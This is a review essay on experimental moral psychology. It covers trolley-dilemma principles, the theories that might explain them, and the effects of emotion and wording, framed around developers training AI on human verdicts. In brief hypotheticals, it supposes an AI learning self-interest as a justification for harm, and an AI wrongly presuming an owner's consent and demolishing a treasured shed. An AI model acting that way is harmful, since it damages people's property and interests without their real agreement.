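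Outside killing, people distinguish less consistently between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect. DeScioli and colleagues wrote pairs of cases to test this. In the means version of one pair, Tina takes heroin pills to relieve a backache. In the side-effect version, Tracy wants aspirin but can't tell it apart from the heroin mixed in with it, so she swallows everything. In their larger, online experiment, people rated the side-effect version as less wrong for eight of 12 offences. Ratings didn't differ significantly for cannibalism, group sex, buying sex or selling sex. Yet when the same people had to say which version was worse, a majority picked the means version for every offence, from 58% for group sex to 92% for polluting the ocean.

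Participants could not answer "equally wrong". DeScioli and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who saw no difference would have split evenly, which is fair. But a forced choice counts someone who uses the distinction only as a tie-breaker the same as someone who cares about it a lot, so it is good evidence for the direction of the effect but poor evidence for its strength. The scenarios also differed between offences in many other ways, so the weak results for sexual offences may come from the particular stories.

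Even on euthanasia, where philosophers have often relied on the distinction between means and side effects, the results conflict. DeScioli and colleagues found that people judged causing a death more harshly when it was a means to an end. Feltz and May cite another series of experiments in which this made no difference and people's judgements depended on the patient's own request.

### Contact and personal force

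Greene and colleagues' results with the pole and the trapdoor suggested that people object to muscular force more than to touch. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated those experiments in 45 countries across every inhabited continent and grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. People in all three clusters judged a sacrifice more harshly when it involved personal force. Personal force therefore has the widest cross-cultural support of the six features, although that support rests on only two stories.

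The evidence that personal force interacts with intention was weaker. In the Western cluster, personal force again mattered more when the harm was a means. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded, so Bago and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They also found no strong association between moral judgements and how individualist or collectivist people were. A developer could therefore expect people almost anywhere to object to a push, but could not assume that people outside the West would accept one when the death is a side effect.

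The Russian data cast some doubt on this point, because they show the same anomaly as the 2006 ratings. In the "foreseen burning" pair, where the death appears to be a side effect, contact lowered ratings by 0.79 points among Russian men and 0.50 among Russian women, more than the 0.56 and 0.41 for "intended burning". The anomaly is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one sample, though it could still be due to the details of one story.

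People also seem to count a push against an action when nobody's life is at stake. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the trolley cases to 75 mothers and their children, aged three to six, at a children's hospital in Mexico City. The threat was a ball rolling towards five children, and the worst outcome was an injury. Among the mothers, 83% would redirect the ball so that it hit one child instead, 60% would use a lever to drop a child with a backpack into its path, and 23% would push that child. The share willing to act fell by 23 percentage points when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and by another 37 when it also required a push.

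The figures for the children were 65%, 55% and 45%. The order was the same, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Jean-Tron and colleagues conclude that the children followed neither principle. With 75 children, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Arutyunova and colleagues cite earlier research in which children of four and five did make both distinctions, so the age at which people begin to make them is still unsettled.

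### Numbers saved

In nearly all of these dilemmas, saving five people results in one death. 89% of people said Denise may turn the trolley, which suggests that the number of lives at stake affects their judgements. But we can't tell from this how much the number matters, or whether saving 50 people would persuade someone whom saving five did not.

Christensen and colleagues recorded how many people each sacrifice in their revised dilemmas would save, in bands ranging from 5–10 people to thousands. They reasoned that a person who weighs consequences should find the sacrifice easier as the number rises, while the number should make no difference to a person who follows an absolute rule. They left the analysis to later work. A learning system can't infer the rate at which people trade lives from verdicts on one-for-five cases, so its behaviour in a one-for-fifty case will reflect its designers'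 assumptions more than the data.

Willingness to accept sacrificing one person to save several varies with culture and sex. In a comparison that Arutyunova and colleagues cite, 81% of American, 63% of Russian and 52% of Chinese respondents considered it permissible to kill one person to save five in the classic trolley case. Their own data show a similar but smaller difference between Western and Russian respondents. Across 30 scenarios, on a scale where 4 means permissible, the average rating was 4.44 for Western men and 3.98 for Russian men. Western women averaged 3.89 and Russian women 3.72, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between men and women in the Western sample was wider than the gap between Western and Russian men.

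These differences fit the pattern Awad and colleagues found across 42 countries, where people ranked the sacrifices alike but accepted them to different degrees. Developers who pooled verdicts from many countries could probably recover that ranking, but their estimate of when an act becomes permissible would depend on how many people they recruited from each country and on the balance of men and women.

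### Unavoidable deaths and personal gain

The evidence on the last two features comes from Christensen and colleagues' own test of their revised dilemmas. They asked 43 students in Spain whether they would carry out each sacrifice, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). The average answers, by feature, were:

| Feature | Average with the feature | Average without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without personal force | 4.72 | 4.07 | 0.65 |
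| Victim would have died anyway | 4.63 | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| Harm is a side effect | 4.55 | 4.24 | 0.31 |
| Agent also saves herself | 4.51 | 4.28 | 0.23 |

In one dilemma about an unavoidable death, a rescue helicopter will crash and kill everyone aboard unless the agent throws out a patient. The students were more willing to sacrifice someone who would die anyway than someone who would otherwise have lived. They may have been counting deaths rather than applying a separate principle, since the patient dies either way and throwing her out adds no deaths. That would help explain why inevitability mattered whether or not the agent used personal force.

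The effect of personal gain is smaller and harder to interpret. It appeared only when the harm was impersonal, where the average was 4.94 if the agent's life was at stake and 4.49 if it was not. When the agent had to kill directly, the averages were 4.08 and 4.06. Because the students were asked what they would do, some of the effect may be self-preservation. This is a serious possibility, since Tassy and colleagues found a gap between choice and judgement. A system trained on such answers might learn to treat self-interest as a justification for harm.

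The effect of the means/side-effect distinction also depended on the other features. It was reliable when the agent was directly involved in the harm (4.33 for side effects and 3.81 for means) but not otherwise (4.77 and 4.66), in line with the interaction that Greene and colleagues reported. There was no reliable effect when the victim would have died anyway. When the agent's own life was at stake, the direction reversed slightly, though this result isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the 46 dilemmas cover 16 combinations of features, with fewer than three stories per combination on average, and many of the comparisons are between different stories.

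### How robust each principle is

A principle can hold across people without holding across stories. The effect of personal force is the most consistent across people, but it has been tested on few stories. The means/side-effect distinction has held across a far wider range of material, though its effect is small without contact. The action principle extends to theft, cheating and littering, but it did not hold in one community or in two of the six Russian comparisons. The evidence for these three is strong enough to conclude that people's judgements track them, at least in the populations where researchers have found them. The evidence for inevitability and personal gain comes from a few dozen stories and one small sample, and this research has largely not measured the effect of saving more than five people.

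How easily people can state a principle has little to do with how robust it is. The means/side-effect distinction was the hardest to justify in the 2006 study, and it may be harder still with the looping track. So few people gave different verdicts on that pair in one session that Hauser and colleagues wrote to participants who had seen only one of the two cases, about 20 weeks later on average, and asked for a verdict on the other. Sixty-eight people gave different verdicts. The researchers set aside 45 whose explanations were blank or relied on facts that weren't in the story. Of the remaining 23, three gave a sufficient reason.

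The sizes in this table come from different designs and scales, so they can't be compared across rows. The percentages for how often people can state a principle are from the 2006 study.

| Principle | Size of the effect | Spread across cultures | How often people can state it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing harm is worse than allowing it | d from 0.13 to 0.84 across six stories about killing | Western samples; four of six stories in Russia; absent in a rural Mayan community | 81% | Robust in Western samples, uneven elsewhere |
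| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 0.87 overall; 0.41 when contact doesn't also change | Western samples, Russia and a rural Mayan community | 32%; 3 of 23 people for the looping track | Robust across many stories, but small without contact |
| Harm by contact or personal force is worse | d = 0.62 for Evan and Frank; d = 0.40 for personal force alone | Personal force: every cultural cluster in a 45-country study | 60% for contact | Robust across people; personal force rests on few stories |
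| Saving more people makes a sacrifice more acceptable | Unknown beyond one life for five | Acceptance of one for five: 81% in the US, 63% in Russia, 52% in China | Unknown | Almost all from a single ratio |
| Harm is less bad if the victim would have died anyway | 0.48 points out of 7 | Students in Spain only | Unknown | One small study |
| A sacrifice is more acceptable if it also saves the agent | 0.23 points out of 7 | Students in Spain only | Unknown | One small study, which asked about choices |

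## Do people follow these principles, or something deeper that produces them?

Experiments have established that people judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, but not why. People may unconsciously follow a rule that contains this distinction. They may instead react to something else, such as how badly things usually turn out when someone sets out to hurt a person, and the distinction may be a by-product. Psychologists and philosophers have developed four main explanations. These are only partly rivals, since one person may judge in several ways and some of the theories are as much about where principles come from as about how people apply them.

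### An unconscious grammar of action

Mikhail and Hauser compare moral judgement to grammar, an analogy Rawls suggested in 1971. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, they unconsciously assign a structure to the sentence, and children learn to do this quickly because the ability is partly innate. In the theory of moral grammar, people likewise assign a structure to an act before they judge it.

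In Footbridge, a reader would analyse the story roughly as follows. She splits it into events and orders them: Frank pushes, the man falls, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five survive. She links causes to effects, and marks the man's death as bad and the rescue as good. Then she works out that Frank plans for the trolley to hit the man as a step towards saving the five. Finally, she applies rules, which Mikhail modelled on legal concepts such as battery and homicide. Frank commits battery on purpose, so she judges his act forbidden. In Switch, the death is a side effect, which a further rule permits if the good achieved is large enough.

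This theory explains why people find the means/side-effect distinction so hard to put into words. People also seem to need some analysis of this kind, because the agent makes the same movement in both versions of the looping track, and people can tell the versions apart only by working out what causes what.

The claim that the grammar is innate has weaker support. Its defenders argue that children acquire the distinction between means and side effects without being taught it. But the action principle, one of the supposed rules, seems to be missing in a rural Mayan community. Defenders can reply that languages also vary within innate limits, but unless they specify the limits on moral rules in advance, few findings could count against them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but denies that this makes morality innate. Groups that face similar problems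 of living together might well invent similar rules.

Personal force is another difficulty for a grammar of causes and intentions. People object more when an agent pushes a man with a pole than when the agent drops him through a trapdoor, even though the man is equally part of the agent's plan in both cases. To explain this, the grammar would need an extra rule about force from the agent's own muscles.

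### Values attached to actions and outcomes

Greene's dual-process theory explains the trolley verdicts as a conflict between a fast emotional reaction against hurting someone up close and slower, controlled reasoning about how many people will live. Switch provokes little emotion, so most people judge it by how many will live. In Footbridge, the emotional reaction usually overrides this reasoning. In support of the theory, researchers have found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring emotion into decisions, are more willing than others to approve of sacrifices like Frank's.

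The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who led the 2006 experiment with Evan and Jeff, argued in 2013 that the two processes behind moral judgement differ in whether they assign value to actions or to outcomes. He rejected the division into emotion and reasoning because each process involves both. Someone who works out that five is more than one still has to care about the five, and an emotional reaction that responds to pushes but not switches, and to means more than side effects, must depend on considerable information processing.

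He took the distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward and punishment. A model-based learner stores a map of what leads to what, and uses it to compare the consequences of its options. A model-free learner stores only a number for each action in each situation. After each attempt, it corrects the number by a fraction α of its error:

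new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If the learner expected 1.3, received 2.0 and has an α of about 0.3, the new value is about 1.5. An action also gains value if it leads to a situation where a valuable action is available, so value spreads backwards along a sequence of steps. The learner ends up with useful habits but no record of what they are for. Likewise, rats that have learned to press a lever for food sometimes keep pressing it when they are too full to want any.

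In the trolley cases, outcome values favour the sacrifice because one death is better than five. Action values depend on how similar actions have turned out in the past. Most people have done or seen pushing that led to distress or punishment, but few have such associations with switches. The same theory explains the action principle, because a model-free learner attaches values mainly to doing things, and so attaches little negative value to Jeff's failure to act. To explain the means/side-effect distinction, Cushman adds that adopting a subgoal can itself count as an action. Denise needs only the subgoal of diverting the trolley, but Frank has to adopt the subgoal of putting a man in its path, and subgoals that involve harming someone have usually turned out badly.

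Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which participants performed harmless actions that look harmful, like firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. They knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion. The reaction was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same thing. If it had come from imagining an injury, watching should have had a similar effect. In other studies, people who said performing such acts would upset them, for instance stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, were more likely to condemn sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart.

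The theory does not easily explain how people rated the case in which Joe knocks a man off the footbridge while running to the switch. If pushing people has a negative value in itself, this collision should have lowered ratings, but Greene and colleagues found that it didn't. Cushman could answer that an accidental-looking collision isn't the kind of push that gets children into trouble. Testing one of his predictions would help to settle the matter. He predicted that people would object less to someone who pushes a man with his buttocks than to someone who uses his hands, even if the force and contact are equal, because using the buttocks is a less typical way to hurt someone.

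### When people have less time to think

Dual-process theorists, including Cushman, usually connect rule-like verdicts with automatic thinking and concern for outcomes with effortful thinking. If they are right, people should accept fewer sacrifices when they are rushed, tired or distracted, and more when they have time to reflect. In 2024, the philosopher Paul Rehren published a meta-analysis of 68 studies testing this prediction, with 14,003 participants. Some experimenters gave people a memory task to do at the same time, and others tired them out beforehand, told them to think carefully or go with their gut, or controlled how long they had to answer.

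The pooled effect was in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). Even this may be too high, because small studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing from the literature. One standard correction for missing studies lowered the estimate to −0.02, and another lowered it to −0.11, though the second method tends to overcorrect. In studies that used only dilemmas about direct bodily harm, where Greene expects the conflict to be strongest, the effect was 0.03.

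A defender might suspect that many of the manipulations failed to change how people were thinking. Rehren found a small significant effect of 0.11 among studies that checked for this change and reported it, but the effect did not differ reliably from that in the other studies. In twelve of the studies, Rehren could also separate concern for outcomes from reluctance to do harm. The effect on concern for outcomes was again 0.11, but it was not significant.

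These results undermine the claim that people need to think hard to favour the greater number. They are less of a problem for the claim that people value both actions and outcomes. As Cushman points out, a trolley case has very few outcomes to consider, so even someone busy memorising dots can probably compare one death with five. But dual-process theorists can't use this defence and also cite the earlier studies in which a memory task did interfere with such judgements, as Cushman did in 2013. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues even points the other way, though Rehren's analysis excluded studies like theirs, which ask what people would do.

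### Rules learned from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn moral rules by ordinary statistical inference. Suppose a child is trying to work out a rule about other people's belongings from what adults object to. The rule could be narrow ("don't break other people's things") or broad ("don't break other people's things or let them get broken"). Everything that violates the narrow rule also violates the broad one, so no example of breaking something can rule out the broad rule.

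The examples can still favour the narrow rule. Assume that the broad rule forbids twice as many things, half of them acts and half omissions, and that the child's examples are a random sample of whatever the true rule forbids. Each example is certain to be an act under the narrow rule, but has a one in two chance of being an act under the broad rule. Five examples that are all acts therefore favour the narrow rule by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. A child who started out thinking the two rules equally likely should now be 97% confident that the rule is only about acts, although nobody has told her that omissions are different.

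Nichols and his collaborators taught adults invented rules in this way. People whose examples of violations were all acts mostly took the rule to apply only to acts, while people who also saw an example of someone allowing the forbidden result took it to cover allowing too. So adults can draw the inference, but this doesn't prove that children learn their morality that way. The theory can also account for cultural differences. Fieldwork could check its prediction that adults in the rural Mayan community criticise children for omissions more often than adults elsewhere do.

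The assumption that the examples are random matters a great deal, because parents may scold children mostly for acts, which are easier to notice than omissions, even if they think the omissions are just as bad. A child who treats the scoldings as a random sample will then learn a narrower rule than her parents follow. The means/side-effect distinction is harder for the theory to explain, because a child has to recognise that a harm is part of someone's plan before she can learn a rule about such harms. That recognition requires much of the analysis that moral grammar describes. The two theories could therefore give the same account of how adults judge Footbridge and differ only on whether the rules are innate.

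### What if everyone did that?

The remaining explanation comes from contractualism, the family of moral theories on which an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it. On this explanation, people sometimes judge an act by asking, in effect, what others would agree to. They might do this by universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested this with threshold problems, where an action does no harm if a few people do it and a lot of harm if many do.

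In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will. In one version, the other 19 aren't interested in catching more fish. In the second version, they all would like to, but hold back because they are worried about the fish.

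John's act has the same consequences in both versions, and there is no rule against the hook. But if everyone who wanted to use it felt free to do so, the fish would survive in the first version, where the others aren't interested, and die out in the second, where they are. Among 608 people, 76% found John's act acceptable in the first version and 44% in the second.

Perhaps people assumed that the others held back because using the hook was wrong. To test this, the researchers told another 250 people that all the holidaymakers would be interested in the hook but were committed to traditional fishing. When too many hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% accepted John's use of the hook. When any number of hooks would be harmless, 93% did, although the other holidaymakers behaved the same way in both cases. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that could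 ruin the fishing without hurting his own business. People still objected more when many others wanted the oil, so they were not just considering whether John's plan would backfire on him.

Levine and colleagues also put the theory into a formula. Let n be the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and let U(n) be how well things would go if they all did it. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

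P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here, τ measures how strongly the consequences affect the judgement, and β is a general tendency to disapprove. With β at zero, a harmless act that leaves U unchanged has a 50% chance of approval. If universal freedom to act would make things worse by one unit and τ is 2, the chance drops to 12%. The calculation counts only the people who would want to act, so it doesn't imply that becoming a dentist is wrong because it would be a disaster if everyone did it. Everyone is free to become a dentist, but few people want to.

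When the researchers varied the number of interested people and the point at which the fish would die out, acceptance fell most sharply around that point, as the formula predicts. But only 27% of the 350 people in this experiment changed their verdict, while 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The experiment started with 700 people, but half failed the comprehension questions. A minority of people therefore seem to use universalization in a special kind of case, and Levine and colleagues don't claim that it is the main way people make moral judgements.

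### What would these people agree to?

When an act affects only one or two others, people can think about agreement more directly, through virtual bargaining. They imagine what those involved would agree to if they could negotiate. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, used this idea to explain when people think it is fine to break a rule. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. Each of 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, either at one price from $100 to $1 million or in a version where the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people said how much they would want to be paid to let someone do these things to their own property.

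People were more likely to approve when the stranger offered more money, and less likely when owners would want more compensation for that kind of damage. Under a strict rule against damaging other people's property, the price would be irrelevant. Many also thought Hank should give the neighbour half the money, or enough to cover the damage. Both are plausible results of a negotiation.

However, most people didn't judge this way. About 60% rejected every offer they saw, and approval rarely passed 50% except when the son's life was at stake. Even among the 123 people who did not follow a strict rule, the compensation the neighbour would likely want affected judgements about five times as strongly as the stranger's offer, on the researchers' logarithmic scales. If people were only comparing the two amounts, both should matter equally. Those willing to bargain at all still seem to have had some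 extra reluctance to do damage.

A second experiment tested whether people cared specifically about the owner's agreement. Hank is offered $1 million to paint the house of Steve, a stranger he can't contact. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else repainted by mistake. If Hank should pay Steve out of general concern for people with unwanted paint, he should pay Carol too. If the aim is to do as much good as possible, he should give the money to charity. Of 163 people, 42% said Hank should accept the offer and pay only Steve, and another 42% said he should refuse it. About 10% wanted him to pay both, 2% chose charity, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol.

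The last experiments varied the neighbour's character. Some people read that he was reasonable and would probably agree to a deal that left him better off. Others read that he was very protective of his house and would probably refuse even such a deal. The first experiment, with 145 people, was inconclusive. In a repeat with 582, people were clearly more likely to say that Hank should paint the house and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. One explanation is that they approved of breaking the rule because the person it protects would have consented. Another is that they expected the protective neighbour to be more upset, so they may have been weighing outcomes. A better test would use a neighbour who would refuse beforehand but not mind afterwards.

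These experiments explain exceptions to rules better than they explain the trolley verdicts. If the six people in Footbridge had to agree on a policy before knowing who would be on the bridge, each would have a five in six chance of being saved by the push, and they might well agree to it. They would accept Switch for the same reason, so this kind of bargain doesn't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Levine and colleagues could say that people have a rule against attacking others because it usually matches what everyone would agree to, and that people apply this rule to Footbridge without working out a new agreement. Levine and colleagues already regard rules as shortcuts that save time and effort, to be set aside when they give a clearly bad answer. It isn't yet known exactly when people set them aside. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*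 (2026), a response to a broader version of this theory, objects that how people choose between ways of judging doesn't depend only on their capacity for computation. Rehren's meta-analysis points the same way, because time pressure and memory tasks reduce that capacity but had only a tiny effect.

### Ruth, Omar and the shed

A new case shows how much the explanations differ. Omar is away and nobody can reach him. A film crew will pay him $20,000 if the old shed in his garden is gone by tonight, and replacing it would cost $2,000. His neighbour Ruth can knock the old shed down with a sledgehammer. She would get nothing, and Omar would be $18,000 better off.

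On the moral grammar theory, Ruth damages someone's property intentionally and as a means, without the owner's consent. If the grammar has a plain rule against this, her act is forbidden at any price. But the theory doesn't specify the rule. Consent matters in the law of battery, and a grammar modelled on law could include a clause about whether the owner would have consented.

Cushman's theory predicts a conflict between the value of the action and the value of its outcome. Smashing other people's belongings has usually turned out badly in the past, but here the outcome is good for everyone. The verdict depends on which value is stronger, and it should be more favourable if Ruth can do the job without swinging a hammer.

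If people learn rules from examples, their verdict depends on which examples they have seen. Someone who has only seen adults object to damage will probably forbid it, but someone who has also seen a neighbour thanked for breaking a window to free a trapped dog may have learned an exception that covers the shed.

Virtual bargaining favours Ruth, since most owners would take the deal, but universalization may not. If everyone felt free to demolish things whenever they thought the owner would profit, some of them would be wrong, and nobody could go on holiday without worrying about their property. The result would be different if the rule covered only cases where the gain was certain, and Levine and colleagues admit that they have no account of how people decide which rule to universalize.

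Small changes to the story further distinguish the theories. In this table, "agreement" means virtual bargaining, and the grammar has no clause about hypothetical consent.

| Change | Moral grammar | Action and outcome values | Learned rules | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew pays $200,000 | No change | More acceptable | No change, unless the examples taught an exception for large gains | More acceptable |
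| The money goes to charity instead of Omar | No change | Little change, or more acceptable | No change | Unacceptable, unless Omar would want to give it |
| Ruth only has to press a remote button | No change | More acceptable | No change | No change |
| Omar is known to refuse such deals | No change | Less acceptable if he would be upset | No change, unless the examples taught an exception for willing owners | Unacceptable |
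| The person judging grew up where neighbours freely alter each other's property | Little change | More acceptable | More acceptable | More acceptable only if Omar would feel the same way |

The experiments with Hank resemble the changes to the price, the recipient and the owner's character. People who were willing to break the rule mostly responded as the agreement theory predicts, while those who rejected every offer seem more like people following a fixed rule. No single theory fits both groups, and a developer who averaged their verdicts would get a system that judges like neither group.

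All four theories can explain the familiar cases, such as why it is wrong to smash a neighbour's shed for fun but fine to knock it down at his request. A developer could collect thousands of verdicts like these without learning what to do about Omar's shed. To learn that, she would need verdicts on cases like those in the table.

The choice between the theories has practical consequences. A system that learned never to damage property without permission would cost Omar $18,000. One that imagined what he would agree to, as Levine and colleagues suggest AI systems might do, would get him the money, but it could also misjudge him and demolish a shed his late father built, which he would not have sold at any price. People also misjudge what others would agree to, sometimes because it suits them. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who persuades himself that his neighbour never liked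 that lawn anyway.

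## How far do emotion, wording and order move moral judgements?

Someone who reads about Omar's shed twice may give two different verdicts, even though Ruth does the same thing both times. The first time, the reader may be sitting beside an overflowing bin. The second time, the text may say that Ruth "takes down" the shed instead of "smashes" it, or the reader may have just judged a burglary. If such influences are strong, they will affect the verdicts a developer collects.

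An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the case, such as disgust at the bin. An integral emotion comes from the case itself, such as horror at the thought of pushing a man to his death. Vividness, one source of emotional salience, is how concretely a description brings the scene to mind.

Only incidental emotion is easy to call irrelevant. The bin has no bearing on what Ruth did, so anyone who judges her more harshly because of it is making a mistake on any plausible moral theory. Horror at a killing, by contrast, may be how people notice that the killing is serious, and someone who felt nothing might judge worse. Vividness is harder to classify, because detail about how a man dies can correct a reader's underestimate of his suffering but can also make one of two equally bad deaths seem worse.

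### Disgust at something else

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes how experimenters hypnotised volunteers to feel disgust at the word "take" or "often", then had them judge wrongdoers in stories with and without that word. Other experimenters sprayed a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk or showed them a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. The disgusted participants judged more harshly, although in the desk and film experiments only those who pay close attention to their own bodily states did so. Landy and Goodwin considered such studies arguably the best evidence then available that emotion drives moral judgement.

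Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, about 20 of them unpublished, and found that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Small studies with weak results also seemed to be missing from the published set. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to add estimates for ten of them, the published average fell to −0.01. A failure to induce enough disgust can't explain these small effects, because nearly all the experimenters had checked that their method worked.

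Later, larger replications have mostly found no effect of disgust on moral judgement. In one of the original experiments, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports a repeat with 1,137 people in 11 samples, in which the confidence interval for the overall effect included zero. One further analysis found harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not harsher than after the sweet one, a pattern that is hard to attribute to disgust. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, found no direct effect among 1,412 people, and no sign that the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their bodies.

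Related experiments suggesting that cleanliness makes people more lenient also failed to replicate. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports original effects of −0.60 and −0.85, from about 40 people each, and replication effects of −0.01 and 0.01. Simone Schnall, who led the original work, replied in *Clean Data* that so many participants in the replications gave extreme ratings that there was little room for an effect to show. This may explain those two results, but each of the other failed replications would need its own explanation.

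The main evidence on the other side is a newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), which found an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies and little sign of publication bias. However, 40 of those studies measured how easily people are disgusted, a lasting trait whose link to harsher judgement is undisputed. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) put that correlation at 0.23. The 61 studies of temporary disgust had an average effect of 0.30. Salvo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed publications, and the studies they list include neither the 11-sample replication nor the two large samples from 2016. Their average effects for dirty surroundings (0.05) and cleansing (0.00) were close to zero. Only sensory methods, such as tastes and smells, had a sizeable effect (0.41).

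Disgust is a popular but weak example of emotion distorting moral judgement. Disgusting tastes and smells may have a small effect, but a developer has little reason to worry about smells in the rooms where people label data.

### Horror at the act itself

There is better evidence that integral emotion affects judgement, and much of it comes from the patients whom dual-process theorists cite. These patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and are unusually willing to accept sacrifices like Frank's. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found this pattern in six people with damage on both sides of the brain. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such research, reports that these patients usually answer normally when a dilemma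 concerns something like tax fraud. When the agent has to do someone serious bodily harm, they answer differently from other people, decide faster and sweat less. Similarly, healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*.

The damage does more than dull emotion, so the patients' judgements do not establish that removing emotion removes the objection to pushing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like a stronger emotional reaction. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore rejects a simple explanation in terms of altered emotion. *Untested Assumptions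 and Tenuous Evidence* objects that the damage affected an area Greene had linked to reasoning in favour of the greater number, so on his theory the patients might have been expected to accept fewer sacrifices.

The most important rival explanation is that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage give little weight to intentions. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that these patients have trouble taking harmful intentions into account, and the lesion review adds that they judge mostly by outcomes. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect depends on what the agent plans, so a patient who pays little attention to plans would accept the push in Footbridge even if his emotions were intact. The results would then be evidence about how people track the means/side-effect distinction, rather than about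 emotion overriding their better judgement.

Research on visual imagery addresses vividness more directly. In 2012, Greene and the psychologist Elinor Amit found that people with a more visual style of thinking, measured by comparing their memory for pictures and for words, disapproved more of sacrificing one person to save several. In a second experiment, a task that interfered with visual imagery reduced disapproval, while a verbal task did not. A third experiment suggested that people resist the sacrifice partly because they picture the person who is sacrificed more than the people who are saved.

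McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus accept fewer sacrifices than other people, and that their skin reacts more strongly. This complicates the explanation above, because such damage often makes it hard to imagine detailed scenes, and one might expect that to make patients accept more sacrifices. Perhaps they can't picture the five survivors either, and are left with their alarm at the killing. Either way, strong feeling doesn't seem to require a detailed mental picture.

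### Does emotion explain the gap between pushing and switching?

Even if emotion affects judgement, it may not be what makes people judge pushing someone more harshly than flipping a switch. Researchers test whether emotion mediates the difference, meaning that the push arouses more emotion, which makes the verdict harsher. Both effects have to be strong for emotion to explain much of the gap. Suppose a push arouses half a standard deviation more horror than a switch, and each standard deviation of horror makes judgements harsher by 0.2 standard deviations. Horror then explains only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations of the gap.

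Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, set out to measure these links. They began with the 44 dilemmas that most earlier brain research relied on. The "personal" dilemmas involve acting up close, and the "impersonal" ones involve acting at a distance. But the personal dilemmas also include beheading a man, smothering a baby and performing painful experiments on children, whereas the impersonal ones include releasing fumes into a room and voting for an environmental policy. Any difference in emotion could therefore come from the gruesome content rather than from how close the action is. In a separate check, people rated the personal dilemmas as more harmful and more graphic.

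In the first experiment, 261 people rated their emotions, read one dilemma, rated their emotions again and then judged the act on a six-point scale of appropriateness. Because earlier work suggested that feelings about the action matter most, Horne and Powell ended each story by reminding readers what they were considering doing. Personal and impersonal dilemmas both increased guilt, hostility and other negative emotions. The average judgement was 2.82 for personal dilemmas and 3.47 for impersonal ones, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The researchers later rewrote eight stories in matched personal and impersonal versions. In one story, a fire will break out on a space station unless the crew vents a module of oxygen, which will kill the astronaut inside. In the personal version, he is stuck in the module's doorway and the agent can push him back in. In the impersonal version, he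 is still on his way out and the agent can press a switch that seals the doorway before he reaches it.

In these experiments, the dilemmas aroused strong emotions, but the emotions were only weakly correlated with the judgements. This counts strongly against the idea that felt emotion explains most of the effect of personal force. It counts less against Cushman's theory, because people can attach a negative value to pushing without having a feeling they can report. Questionnaires also measure emotion imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

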